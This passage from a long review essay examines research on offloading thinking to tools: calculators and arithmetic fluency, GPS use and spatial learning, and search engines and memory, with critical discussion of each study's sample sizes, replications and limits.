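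Hodgen and colleagues report that pupils from the project schools also used calculators less often. The difference was small on the stamps problem, where seven of them used a calculator, compared with nine pupils from the other schools. The difference in written multiplication was larger, with one pupil from the project schools setting the sum out in columns, compared with seven from the other schools. Still, years of free access to calculators had not made the project schools' pupils dependent on them. Their teachers had expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using, whereas pupils in the other schools had little practice making that choice.

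The wider results were less impressive. At age seven, after allowing for pupils' general attainment, the former project schools had more pupils with high marks in mathematics and more with low marks. Judging by their teachers' comments, this may have been because open-ended tasks stretched the children who were doing well but gave less structured help to those who were not. By age eleven, the researchers found no substantial difference between the two groups of schools in either national assessments or their own tests of number concepts.

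The time these schools saved on written methods seems to have gone into mental arithmetic, where teachers had directed it, and did not produce better mathematics in every area. Similarly, in the laboratory, people who copied patterns with little effort learned them only if they knew a test was coming. The comparison is limited because the interview groups were small, schools were not randomly assigned to the project, and the project schools had gone back to teaching some written methods under the national curriculum. Still, it is one of the few studies of calculators to cover years of schooling.

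### The case for fluency first

Many psychologists and teachers think children should know basic arithmetic by heart before they use a calculator for any of it. Nicole McNeil, a psychologist at the University of Notre Dame, explained to Education Week (2023) that a child who still has to count on from 8 to work out 8 + 5 has few mental resources left for the rest of a multistep problem, such as deciding which step comes next.

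This is Whitehead's argument about operations people can perform without thinking, applied to a seven-year-old. But if the goal is to free working memory, a calculator should do that just as well, without years of practice. Defenders of fluency therefore need to show that practice gives children something a calculator doesn't.

In a 2008 experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, third graders, aged eight or nine, spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers, and others read them off a calculator. Both groups were then tested on the problems they had studied and on new ones. Children who knew few multiplication facts at the start did better if they had worked out the answers themselves, and the benefit may have extended to the new problems. Working out the answers made less difference for children who already knew more facts.

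Kmicikewycz took this to mean that calculators "can help kids who already have a strong foundation", as he said in a Vanderbilt University release (2008). The result supports a slightly narrower claim, that using the calculator hindered the stronger pupils less, not that they learned more with it. A single lesson is also limited evidence about years of use. But the experiment does isolate what a beginner stands to lose, which is the effort of producing the answer.

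People may still be able to make that effort when calculators are allowed. In an experiment by Aryn Pyke and Jo-Anne LeFevre, adults learned a made-up arithmetic with letters, in which A + 2 = C. Some had two seconds to try to recall each answer before a calculator appeared. The title of their 2011 paper states that calculator use "need not undermine" the ability to retrieve such facts from memory.

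Some classroom evidence also counts against a strict rule that pupils must be fluent in arithmetic before they use calculators. Ellington's dissertation found that low-ability pupils in all grades improved their paper-and-pencil skills after lessons with calculators. These pupils should suffer most if calculators harm those with weak arithmetic. Hembree and Dessart, however, found a slight loss among low attainers, small enough to be due to chance. Ellington's result may be compatible with the multiplication experiment because "low ability" covers many kinds of pupil, including teenagers who know their tables but struggle with algebra. A calculator may help these teenagers get on with the algebra but deprive an eight-year-old of the chance to learn the tables.

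Routine calculation also includes skills of different value. Nearly every larger calculation or estimate uses number facts such as 7 × 8 = 56, whereas many adults rarely need to multiply three-digit numbers in columns. The calculator-aware schools largely dropped such written methods but increased mental practice, so their results are evidence only about the loss of written procedures. Loveless reports that some mathematicians and parent groups think these procedures matter too, because pupils come to understand the structure of mathematics by mastering them. Pupils in the former project schools did no worse on tests of number concepts at age eleven, which counts against that view, though by then they too had learned some written methods.

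How children should become fluent in arithmetic is a separate dispute. *What the Science of Learning Teaches Us About Arithmetic Fluency* (McNeil et al., 2025) describes a long debate between supporters of flashcards and timed drills and supporters of play and "thinking strategies". The paper criticizes the usual compromise, a "balanced" approach, as too vague to guide teachers.

### Noticing a wrong answer

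A working calculator still gives wrong answers when the user presses a wrong key or chooses the wrong operation. To test whether people notice wrong answers, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, programmed an on-screen calculator to give American undergraduates false results on certain problems. They counted students as suspicious if they re-entered the calculation or typed in the right answer instead of the calculator's. In the first study, the calculator added 15 per cent to two answers. In the second, it added 120 per cent and also made two errors that broke a basic rule of arithmetic.

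| Study | Sum | Correct answer | Calculator showed | Users who became suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| First | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| Second | 1994 − 1942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| Second | 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | about 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| Second | −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| Second | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

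Of the students who used the calculator for the division, 85 per cent showed no sign of doubt even when an answer was more than double the correct one. They missed more errors in the harder sums, where people most need a calculator. A student can check the division by noticing that 12 × 500 is 6,000 and 12 × 600 is 7,200, so the answer must lie between 500 and 600. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never made such estimates before calculating.

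These figures may understate how many students had doubts, since some may have felt uneasy and moved on. At the end of the second study, 47 of 120 said in a comment box that they had suspected the calculator, compared with 4 of 120 in the first study.

Presenting sums as stories made students more suspicious of the calculator's answers when the errors were large. In the second study, half the students saw bare sums, and half saw some of the same sums as stories. The subtraction became a question about how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, and the calculator gave an implausible 114. Students who read the stories were more likely to become suspicious, both in this study and in a third with 122 students. In the first study, where the calculator gave the grandmother's age as 60, the story made no reliable difference.

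The third study tested whether students were not trying. LaCour and colleagues told them that 12 of the top 15 per cent of performers would win a $5 gift card. These students scored higher on a separate numeracy test than those in the first two studies, which suggests that the prize made them work harder. But they were no more likely than students in the second study to notice the false answers. In the game with reminders, by contrast, paying people for good decisions did reduce their preference for the easier option. The results may differ because money can persuade people to try harder but cannot give them a sense of how large an answer should be.

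In all three studies, students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to notice that something was wrong, but they were no less likely to use the calculator, even for problems as easy as −9 × −7. Knowing arithmetic helped them more to recognise when the calculator was wrong than to do without it. This is the best answer in the calculator research to the objection that a machine can free working memory as well as practice can.

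The experiments do not show that calculators had weakened the students' judgement. That would take a comparison with people who had grown up without calculators, and LaCour and colleagues regard such a controlled experiment as impractical or impossible. They cite several studies that link habitual calculator use with weaker mathematical skill, but people who find arithmetic hard have more reason to use a calculator. The students also had good reason to trust the device, since calculators almost never miscalculate, nobody had warned them, and this one had worked properly on two problems before it gave false answers. Even students who became suspicious of the subtraction used the calculator about as often on the problems that followed.

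## Satellite navigation and knowledge of places

Most adults learned division once, at school, and now leave it to a calculator, but they must learn the layout of every new town. A phone can spare them that learning each time. Researchers usually call navigation apps and in-car devices "GPS", after the American satellite system. They have studied what people learn on a single guided trip and how well habitual users find their way without guidance.

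### Mental maps and chains of turns

Suppose a visitor walks from a station to a museum by turning left at the bank and right at the church. The visitor can remember the route as those two turns, or build what psychologists call a cognitive map by learning where the station, bank, church and museum lie in relation to one another. Either method works for a second trip. But if roadworks close the street by the church, the remembered turns no longer work, while a visitor with a cognitive map can work out another way.

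*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) explains that navigating by a mental map and navigating by a memorized chain of turns rely on different parts of the brain. Mental maps depend on the hippocampus, which also supports memory for events. Chains of turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which also supports habits such as riding a bicycle. Damage to one system impairs only the method that depends on it. Turn-by-turn guidance resembles the chain of turns because the user only has to respond to each cue with a turn, but the user doesn't have to remember the chain because each instruction arrives when it is needed.

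Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, looked for this difference in the brain. They gave 24 people a two-hour tour of Soho in London, and the next day scanned them while they watched films of walks through its streets. In half the films, participants chose the best way to a goal at each junction, and in the other half the researchers told them which button to press. Each time participants entered a new street, activity at the back of the right hippocampus followed the change in the number of connecting streets, but only when they were choosing the route themselves.

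Some films included a detour, which forced participants to replan their route. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex then rose with the number of possible paths just beyond the next junction, but again only when participants were finding their own way. The researchers used a more lenient statistical test for this result than for the main hippocampal one.

The detours matter because planning is a form of higher-order thinking. Turn-by-turn guidance takes over the planning and leaves the driver only to make the turns, so unlike a calculator, it replaces more than routine cognition. However, the scans recorded brain activity during only one session, so they cannot show that an unused ability fades.

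### What people learn on a guided trip

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes the best-known experiment on guided walking, by Toru Ishikawa and colleagues. Sixty-six people walked to six places in a city, each 157 to 325 yards away on a route with three turns. Twenty-two used a phone with GPS, 23 used a paper map, and the rest walked the routes with a researcher before finding their own way.

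GPS users walked farther and stopped more often than both the people who used paper maps and those who had already walked the routes. They also walked more slowly, made larger errors in judging directions and drew less accurate sketch maps than the people who had already walked the routes, whose experience gave them an advantage. The study's abstract, which the blog post *GPS versus maps versus direct experience* (2008) reproduces, does not report whether GPS users also differed from map users on those last three measures. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an early GPS phone was awkward to use than that it taught people less than a paper map. Ishikawa's team pointed to unfamiliar technology and a screen too small to show the walker's position and destination together.

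*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled 81 results from 18 of them. The results are expressed as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. A negative correlation means that people who used GPS, or used it more, did worse.

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
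| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

The first two relationships are small. A correlation of −0.18 means that GPS use accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in what people knew about a place. The figure also combines experiments with surveys of habitual users, and the surveys gave more consistent results. Of six experiments that compared GPS users with other groups, two found that GPS users learned less, two found that they learned more on at least one measure, and two found no difference. The two favourable results are weak, because GPS users in one experiment could use GPS during the test, and those in the other drew more paths on a map but no more landmarks.

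The wayfinding result mostly measures assisted performance, because nearly all the experiments tested people while they had the GPS. Six of nine experiments found that GPS improved wayfinding, and Ishikawa's team ran the two that found it made wayfinding worse. Miola and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly tested how well people plan a route after using GPS, which the claim about deskilling depends on. They also judged that about 69 per cent of the studies had a moderate or high risk of bias.

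In an experiment by Stefan Münzer and colleagues, people who followed GPS-style route guidance made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or compass, but they learned less about the layout of the area. The pattern-copying experiments showed a similar trade-off.

The poorer learning has two main explanations. One is divided attention, since a person looking at a screen cannot also look at the street. The other is that people who make no decisions about the route have no reason to notice where they are. *How is GPS used?* (Topete, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated driving study by Fenech and colleagues in which drivers given spoken directions had poorer memory for scenes and took longer when they tried to repeat the route. Spoken directions don't require anyone to look at a screen, so looking at a screen cannot fully explain the poorer learning.

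### Do heavy users lose the skill?

A person who learns little about an area on one GPS-guided trip can still learn it later without the phone. Deskilling would mean that years of guidance had made learning the area harder. To look for deskilling, Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each person's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed questions, then had everyone solve two virtual mazes without GPS.

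In one maze, 12 paths led from a central platform, with pyramids, mountains and other landmarks in the distance. Participants saw the paths in pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. They could memorize a response, such as "go left when I see the pyramids", or form a mental map of where the path lay relative to the landmarks. The researchers then changed the pairs, so that a path that had been on the left might now be on the right. Someone who had memorized "go left" would then choose the wrong path, but someone with a mental map would still find the object.

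People with more lifetime GPS use did somewhat worse on the first test with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In the other maze, they noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26) and drew poorer maps (−0.22). Dahmani and Bohbot calculated 33 correlations between GPS habits and maze performance. Nine were statistically significant, and in all nine, heavier use went with worse performance.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for another test. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first visit tended to decline more in map drawing (−0.52). They also tended to decline more on the second test with changed pairs (−0.68), which partly measures whether people learn from their mistakes on the first. But hours of use were almost unrelated to change on the first test (0.05), even though heavy users had done worse on that test three years earlier.

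With only thirteen people and the two adjustments Dahmani and Bohbot made for starting differences, a conventional two-sided test would count a correlation as significant only if it was stronger than about 0.60 in either direction. The map-drawing result would miss that threshold, though it passed the one-sided test they used. The confidence interval for the strongest result ran from −0.91 to −0.10, so the real relationship could be very strong or very weak. The follow-up was also unplanned, and many of the original participants had moved away or could not be reached. The findings are a good reason to run a larger study, but Dahmani and Bohbot themselves warn against drawing strong conclusions from them.

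### Poor navigators may use GPS more

Even a large study of habitual GPS users would face the problem of reverse causation. If heavy users navigate poorly, GPS may have weakened their skill, or they may use it because they were already poor navigators.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that the second explanation is unlikely. If people were using GPS to compensate for a poor sense of direction, those with more hours of use should rate their own sense of direction lower, but the correlation between the two was only 0.07.

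But self-ratings were a poor guide to how well these people navigated. They were unrelated to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did slightly worse after the pairs changed. A poor navigator could rely on GPS after getting lost a few times without reporting a poor sense of direction. Among the 13 who returned, the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating was 0.29, with a confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.98. This interval covers nearly every possible value, so the result cannot rule out reverse causation.

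Topete and colleagues questioned 249 young adults and tested how well 61 of them learned the positions of eight buildings on a virtual campus. People who felt more dependent on GPS did worse on the test (−0.34), rated their sense of direction lower (−0.56) and were more anxious about finding their way (0.43). The researchers say they cannot tell from their data which came first, but they suggest a possible cycle in which people who lack confidence use GPS, get less practice and become less able to do without it.

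Their survey also gives some support to the view that people offload sensibly. On a scale from 0 for "never" to 2 for "often or always", participants' average GPS use was 1.21 for time and traffic estimates and 0.96 for turn-by-turn directions. Even drivers who know the roads very well can't know from memory about a crash that happened ten minutes ago, so checking the traffic adds to what they know. Participants also said they used GPS less as places became more familiar, whether their sense of direction was good or poor. If these self-reports are accurate, people use GPS most in unfamiliar places, where they have the most to learn.

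Other studies of habitual users have had mixed results. Ishikawa reported in 2019 that people with more experience of in-car navigation remembered the shape of routes less well, even after allowing for sense of direction and spatial aptitude. That makes reverse causation less likely, but Topete and colleagues note that the navigation test had only three trials. *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation performance.

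Age may matter, as it seems to with calculators. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older adults who relied more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. The researchers suggest that confidence may determine who uses GPS, and that these drivers may have developed their skills before it became common. In *Does GPS Use Impair Navigation Skills?*, He, Protzko and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,065 adults, and their results were consistent with the worry that GPS makes it harder for younger people to develop those skills. But they measured sense of direction by self-report, and younger and older adults differ in many ways besides GPS use.

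The most direct way to separate cause from effect is to assign people to use GPS for a long time. In one experiment that came close to this, reviewed by Miola and colleagues, participants used augmented-reality glasses with GPS for about three hours a week over three months. The researchers found no significant effect on their wayfinding or their ability to judge directions. Miola and colleagues rated the experiment at high risk of bias, and three months is short compared with years of driving. Still, the claim that GPS use causes a lasting loss of navigation ability rests mainly on correlations, while the claim that people learn less about a place on a GPS-guided trip has at least some experimental support.

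### Keeping people involved

If guidance impairs learning because it leaves people with nothing to decide, a tool that leaves them some of the planning should do less harm. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding* reports an experiment in which people using a tool that showed a route simply followed it, and later recognised fewer scenes than people using a paper map with no route marked. However, people using a paper map have to do the work that GPS would have saved them.

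Removing the turn instructions may not be enough to prevent memory impairment, either. Gardony and colleagues tested a navigation aid that told people only the distance and direction to their goal. Users had to choose their own turns, but the aid still impaired their memory of the environment, which Gardony and colleagues attributed to divided attention. Dahmani and Bohbot agree that attention matters, but they think disengagement is the main problem with ordinary GPS.

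They suggest that future devices could name landmarks in their instructions to draw people's attention back to their surroundings, but they did not test the idea. "Turn left at the church" gives a driver a reason to look at the church, but the driver is still turning on cue and isn't told where the church is in relation to the station or the museum. To show that such guidance builds a mental map, researchers would have to test not only whether people recognize landmarks better, but also whether they can point towards places they can't see or find a new route without help. *Rethinking GPS navigation* explores a more radical design, which replaces turn-by-turn instructions with sounds intended to help people build mental maps.

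Research on pilots suggests that people using GPS can stay more aware of their position if they take a more active part in navigating. In *The Effects of GPS and Moving Map Displays on Pilot Navigational Awareness* (Casner, 2007), pilots flew a cross-country route with GPS and a moving map, which shows the aircraft's position as it flies. Casner found a marked gap between how aware they thought they were of their position and how aware they proved to be. In a second experiment, different pilots took a more active role by pointing out geographical features along the way. Their measured awareness improved significantly, although the equipment still did the navigating.

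The pilots used some of their spare attention to learn where they were, but, as in the pattern-copying experiments, they did so because the researcher had asked them to. Pointing out features is also not always practical, because pilots in cloud cannot see the ground and busy pilots may not have time to look.

The gap in the first experiment also matters for whether people can tell when a tool is wrong. Pilots who overestimate their awareness have little reason to check the display, and may discover the problem only when the display fails. Flying's *Keeping Cognitive Skills Sharp* reports that 16 experienced pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator kept most of their manual flying skills but often struggled to track their position without GPS and a map display. Working equipment can also mislead people. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of Inuit travellers in northern Canada, where the direct route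 on a GPS device may be unsafe. Travellers who can read the wind and snowdrifts can judge the route before they follow it.

### Where the freed attention goes

A driver who doesn't have to plan a route might pay more attention to the road. Miola and colleagues describe a study by Cochran and Dickerson in which the same people drove with GPS and with printed directions, and made fewer driving errors with GPS. This fits the idea that guidance frees attention, but printed directions are distracting to read at the wheel, so the study does not show that drivers have more attention to spare with GPS than on a route they know. GPS also doesn't always make a journey feel easier. In Ishikawa's 2008 experiment, GPS users found the task harder than people who had walked the routes before.

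None of these studies measured whether GPS users did more higher-order thinking. The studies in Miola and colleagues' review measured knowledge of places, wayfinding and sense of direction. A driver following GPS instructions might plan a meeting, talk to a passenger or daydream, and these measures would not show which.

The closest evidence on whether GPS use affects other kinds of thinking concerns two spatial skills: imagining an object from another angle and imagining a scene from another position. Ruginski and colleagues found that people who used GPS more did worse at both, and proposed that this partly explained why they also learned new layouts less well. Topete and colleagues found no significant link between GPS dependence and either skill, though they tested only 61 people on imagining a scene from another position. Neither study found that heavier GPS users were better at these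 skills, and the first result, if it holds, would be evidence of harm.

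## Search engines and what people remember

GPS affects what people know about places, but search engines could have a wider effect because people can use them to look up almost any fact instead of remembering it. The "Google effect" is the tendency to forget information that is easy to find again. If the effect is real, people who search a lot remember less. That would count against condition 3 if harder thinking draws on remembered knowledge.

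The idea comes from the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, who reported four experiments in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). People answered trivia questions or typed trivia into a computer, and the researchers measured what was on participants' minds or what they remembered. No participant searched the internet during the experiments.

### Sharing memory with a machine

Wegner had already developed the theory of transactive memory, in which people who live or work together divide up what they remember. In a couple, one partner may remember relatives' birthdays and the other when the car insurance runs out. Each can draw on more information than they remember themselves, as long as they know what kinds of things the other remembers.

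Sparrow and colleagues proposed that the internet had become a memory partner of this kind. But unlike a spouse, who can mention unprompted that the insurance runs out on Friday, a search engine helps only someone who thinks to ask.

The theory led to two predictions, either of which could be right without the other. The first was that people who don't know an answer will think of computers, as a husband might think of his wife when he forgets a birthday. The second was that people will remember less of what they expect to find again, and more about where to find it. The first experiment tested the first prediction, and the other three tested the second.

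### Do hard questions make people think of computers?

In the first experiment, students answered a block of easy yes-or-no trivia questions and a block of hard ones, such as whether Benjamin Franklin gave piano lessons. After each block, they pressed a key to indicate whether each word they saw was red or blue, while trying to remember a six-digit number. The method works because people are slower to identify a word's colour when they already have its subject in mind, since the word distracts them more.

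After hard questions, students took 712 milliseconds on average to respond to computer words such as "browser" and 591 for general words such as "piano". After easy questions, the averages were 603 and 559. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that not knowing an answer made students think of computers.

In *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated only this one of the four experiments. They set out to replicate 21 experiments from the two journals, and when a paper contained several, their rule was to take the first with a statistically significant result. Here they tested whether people respond more slowly to computer words than to general words after hard questions. The original experiment, with 69 participants, found an effect of 0.37, expressed as a correlation. The replication, with 234, found 0.05,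 which is small enough to be due to chance. The replication had about an 81 per cent probability of detecting an effect half as large as the original.

The replication differed from the original experiment. Sparrow's team did not respond to requests for materials beforehand, so Camerer and colleagues programmed the task from the published description. Afterwards, they learned that students in the original study had received a new six-digit number for each word, whereas theirs had kept one number in mind for the whole block. They thought this was unlikely to explain the failure to replicate but could not rule it out. Sparrow also objected that the original data dated from 2006 and that some of the words, such as the search engine names AltaVista and Lycos, were obsolete.

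Hesselmann (2020) addressed these objections in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*. The German participants got a new number before each word, and the computer words included "smartphone" and "WhatsApp", which other people had rated as strongly related to the internet. Among the 89 people in the main analysis, responses after hard questions averaged 821 milliseconds for computer words and 825 for other words. A statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect by about five to one.

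Hesselmann also found problems in the original analysis. In the paper's main text, the researchers tested whether hard questions increased the distraction by comparing responses to "Google" and "Yahoo" with responses to the brand names "Target" and "Nike". They did not explain why they chose those four words, and each student's score depended on a single response to each. If they chose the words after seeing the data, chance could easily have produced the result.

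These failures are good evidence against an automatic mental link between hard questions and computers, or at least against one strong enough for this method to detect. People may still look things up often. When Hesselmann asked participants what they normally did about a hard general knowledge question, 57 of the 78 who replied said they searched online. Neither replication tested memory, so they provide no evidence about the second prediction.

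### Do people remember less of what they can find again?

The second experiment was the most direct test. Participants read 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain", and typed them into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The researchers also told half of each group to try to remember the statements. Then everyone wrote down as many as they could.

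| What participants believed | Recall if not told to remember | Recall if told to remember |
|---|---|---|
| The computer would erase the statements | 31% | 29% |
| The computer would save the statements | 22% | 19% |

People who expected the file to be available recalled about a third less than those who didn't. Telling people to remember made no reliable difference, whereas in the pattern-copying experiments, people who expected a memory test learned far more. Participants who trusted the file may have seen little point in trying to remember, even when told to. But judging from the statistics, each group had only about 15 people, too few to detect a modest benefit from the instruction.

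In the third experiment, 28 people typed 30 statements and read after each one that the computer had saved it, saved it in a named folder, or erased it. They later saw all the statements again, half of them with a changed name or date, and judged whether each was exactly what they had read. They were right for 93 per cent of erased statements, 88 per cent of those saved without a named folder, and 85 per cent of those saved in a named folder. The drop for saved statements was much smaller than in the second experiment, probably because recognising a statement is easier than recalling it.

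The participants were not very good at remembering whether statements had been saved, or where. Asked whether the computer had saved or erased a statement, they were right for 61 to 66 per cent of the saved ones and 51 per cent of the erased ones, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They picked the correct folder for only 23 per cent of the statements saved in a folder.

In the fourth experiment, 32 people typed statements that the computer saved in folders with names such as "Facts" and "Data". They recalled where a statement was saved more often (49 per cent) than the statement itself (23 per cent). The comparison was biased towards the folders because the researchers gave a hint when asking about them ("What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?") but none when asking for the statements. Sparrow and colleagues acknowledged this difference.

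They also suggested that people remember where information is mainly when they have forgotten the information itself. Their figures do not support this very well. On average, participants recalled both the statement and its folder 17 per cent of the time, only the statement 11 per cent, only the folder 30 per cent, and neither 38 per cent. They were therefore more likely to recall the folder when they remembered the statement (17 out of 28, or about 61 per cent) than when they had forgotten it (30 out of 68, or about 44 per cent). The experiment also had no group whose statements the computer erased, so it cannot show whether saving reduces recall.

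### Repeating the memory experiments

KQED's *Recent studies on the “Google effect” add to evidence* reports that researchers at a 2018 meeting of the Association for Psychological Science described repeated failures to replicate the finding that people remember deleted information better than saved information.

Schooler and Storm (2021), in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, offered a possible explanation. In their first experiment, participants remembered deleted statements better than saved ones if saving had worked in a practice round, but showed no difference if it had failed. A second experiment, covering ten topics, found the effect again after reliable practice. Saving one list also helps people learn another only when saving is reliable, and this benefit disappeared when students could not open the folder. Runge and colleagues also found worse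 memory for saved verbal material in the last of their three experiments.

McGill University's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* objects that this explanation leaves it unclear why later participants needed a practice round when the original study had none. Its third experiment did include a practice trial in which people could open their folders, but the second experiment did not, and it produced the larger memory loss. Participants in the second experiment may have trusted the computer without practice, or the small experiment may have overestimated the effect. The evidence now supports the narrower claim that people remember less of what they save if they have good reason to trust the saved copy.

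Most people have often seen search engines work, so they may meet this condition every day. But typing a statement into a file differs from searching. *Information without knowledge*, a 2021 paper by Matthew Fisher, Adam Smiley and Tito Grillo, tested searching itself. In one task, participants had to read about autism treatments on the American Psychological Association's website. Some searched for the page, and others received the same text or a direct link to it. KQED reports that across five experiments, those who searched scored lower on a quiz about what they had read. Everyone had read the same information and knew that a quiz would follow.

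This is stronger evidence than the trivia experiments because people used a real search engine and read something they might want to understand. However, it does not compare them with people who have no search engine, who might never have found the text.

### A meta-analysis with very different outcomes

Gong and Yang (2024), in a meta-analysis also called *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants aged 12 to 89. They describe the average effect as moderate and statistically significant. They divided the studies into five types. A positive number means a stronger "Google effect", though the studies measured it differently.

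| Type of study | Pooled effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (demands on working memory) | 0.73 | 0.22 to 1.24 |
| Behavioural patterns | 0.39 | 0.16 to 0.61 |
| Confidence in one's own memory and thinking | 0.91 | 0.23 to 1.59 |
| Cognitive measurement | 0.56 | −0.15 to 1.28 |
| Brain and other physical measures | 1.01 | −0.12 to 2.13 |

We can learn much less about memory from these results than the title suggests. The studies that Gong and Yang cite as examples include one on reading exams on screen or on paper, one on whether having a smartphone nearby disrupts working memory, and one on a smartphone program for training older people's memory. The confidence studies measure how good people think their memory is, and that can rise while their memory gets worse. Individual effect sizes ranged from −0.85 to 4.38, and the largest is implausible for ordinary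 internet use. The pooled average therefore does not estimate how much people forget because they can search.

Gong and Yang conclude that people with more knowledge are less susceptible to the effects of internet use. This would matter a good deal for condition 3 if it were well supported, but they did not include prior knowledge when they analysed what might explain the differences between studies. Their analysis covered publication year, region, sex, age, sample size and type of study.

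### Feeling more knowledgeable after a search

Forgetting a fact does less harm if people know they have forgotten it, since they can look it up again. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) ran nine experiments on whether people can tell what they know from what they can find online. In the basic design, some participants searched the internet for explanations of everyday things and others did not. All then rated how well they could answer unrelated questions that no one had looked up, such as why Swiss cheese has holes or how tornadoes form. The searchers rated themselves higher.

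*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated this in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their own ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the extra confidence cannot come from having read more or better information.

Higher confidence is overconfidence only if it exceeds what people can do, and the 2015 experiments did not test whether it did. Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, had 166 people write answers to questions from the same set, some with the internet and some without. Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a seven-point scale, and independent raters scored the answers on a scale with the same maximum.

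Before writing, people overestimated their answers by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 points without it. Afterwards, they overestimated them by 0.55 and 0.25 points. The effect sizes were only 0.19 and 0.16, and the differences passed a one-sided statistical test but would narrowly miss the usual two-sided one. Because participants were judging answers they wrote with the internet available, the study shows a slight tendency to overrate work done with a search engine, which is different from mistaking the internet's knowledge for one's own.

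Researchers disagree about why searching makes people feel more knowledgeable. Lew and Flanagin (2024) discuss the possibility that people already feel they know the answer and a quick search confirms it. They point out that earlier studies of this illusion had not measured that initial feeling. The explanation also does not easily explain one of the 2015 experiments, in which searchers felt more knowledgeable even when the search engine found no answer.

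Mattes and Pieschl suggest instead that people have lower standards for a good explanation than researchers do. Participants judged their own answers more accurately when they had the raters' scoring guide. This makes the problem look easier to correct, though few people have a scoring guide when they search at work.

In the experiments on reading and quizzes, people who searched learned less than those who didn't, but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material. This combination may be a bigger problem than forgetting alone for the claim that offloading frees people for higher-order thinking, because overconfident searchers, like the pilots who overestimated how well they knew their position, have little reason to study further or check an answer.

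### Why reasoning depends on stored knowledge

In *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text* (1988), Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie tested how much readers rely on what they already know. They divided 64 American pupils aged about 12 to 14 into four equal groups by reading ability (good or poor) and knowledge of baseball (high or low). Each pupil read an account of half an inning, then re-enacted it with a model field and figures, retold it, summarised it and picked out its most important ideas.

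Knowledge of baseball improved performance on every measure. Poor readers who knew the game did better than good readers who did not. A reader who knows that a runner can score even when the batter is out can follow such a play as a single event, while someone who doesn't must work out each step or memorise it as an isolated fact. A search engine could supply the rule, but the reader would first have to notice it was missing, and each search would interrupt the story.

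In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master lost nearly all of this advantage. The master knew thousands of common arrangements and could remember several pieces as one familiar group, but did not have a much better memory in general.

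Stored knowledge could help with harder thinking because working memory holds only a few items, but each item can be a whole group of facts the person already knows. A chess master who sees a familiar defence as one item has room left to consider the next move. Saving information outside the head also frees working memory, but it does not make the remaining material easier to understand.

Both studies have limits as evidence about search engines. They measured comprehension and memory, not planning or judgement. Pupils who knew baseball may also have found the story more interesting. Chase and Simon tested only three players, although later research has confirmed that stronger players remember real positions much better and found that they also remember random positions slightly better. The chess master learned those patterns through years of play and study, not by memorising isolated facts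 of the kind people look up online.

Benjamin Storm argues that habitual searching interferes with building such knowledge. People organise information into "schemas", such as a general idea of how an inning works, and develop them partly by retrieving what they know. Storm told UC Santa Cruz (2018) that someone who always searches retrieves less from memory and loses the chance to build "deeper, higher-level learning structures". This link between the Google effect and poorer reasoning is plausible, but none of the experiments on saving or searching followed people long enough to test it.

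### Facts that are not worth remembering

But nobody needs to know everything. One statement in the 2011 experiments, for example, gave Antarctica's international dialling code, 672. McGill University argues that forgetting such facts may be a sensible adaptation, and that leaving trivia to computers can let people focus on what matters.

A theory called the rational analysis of memory supports the first part of this argument. As Lael Schooler, who is not Storm's co-author, describes it, retrieving a memory has a cost, including the time it takes to search for it and consider it. In the theory's usual form, retrieval is worthwhile when

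*p* × *G* > *C*,

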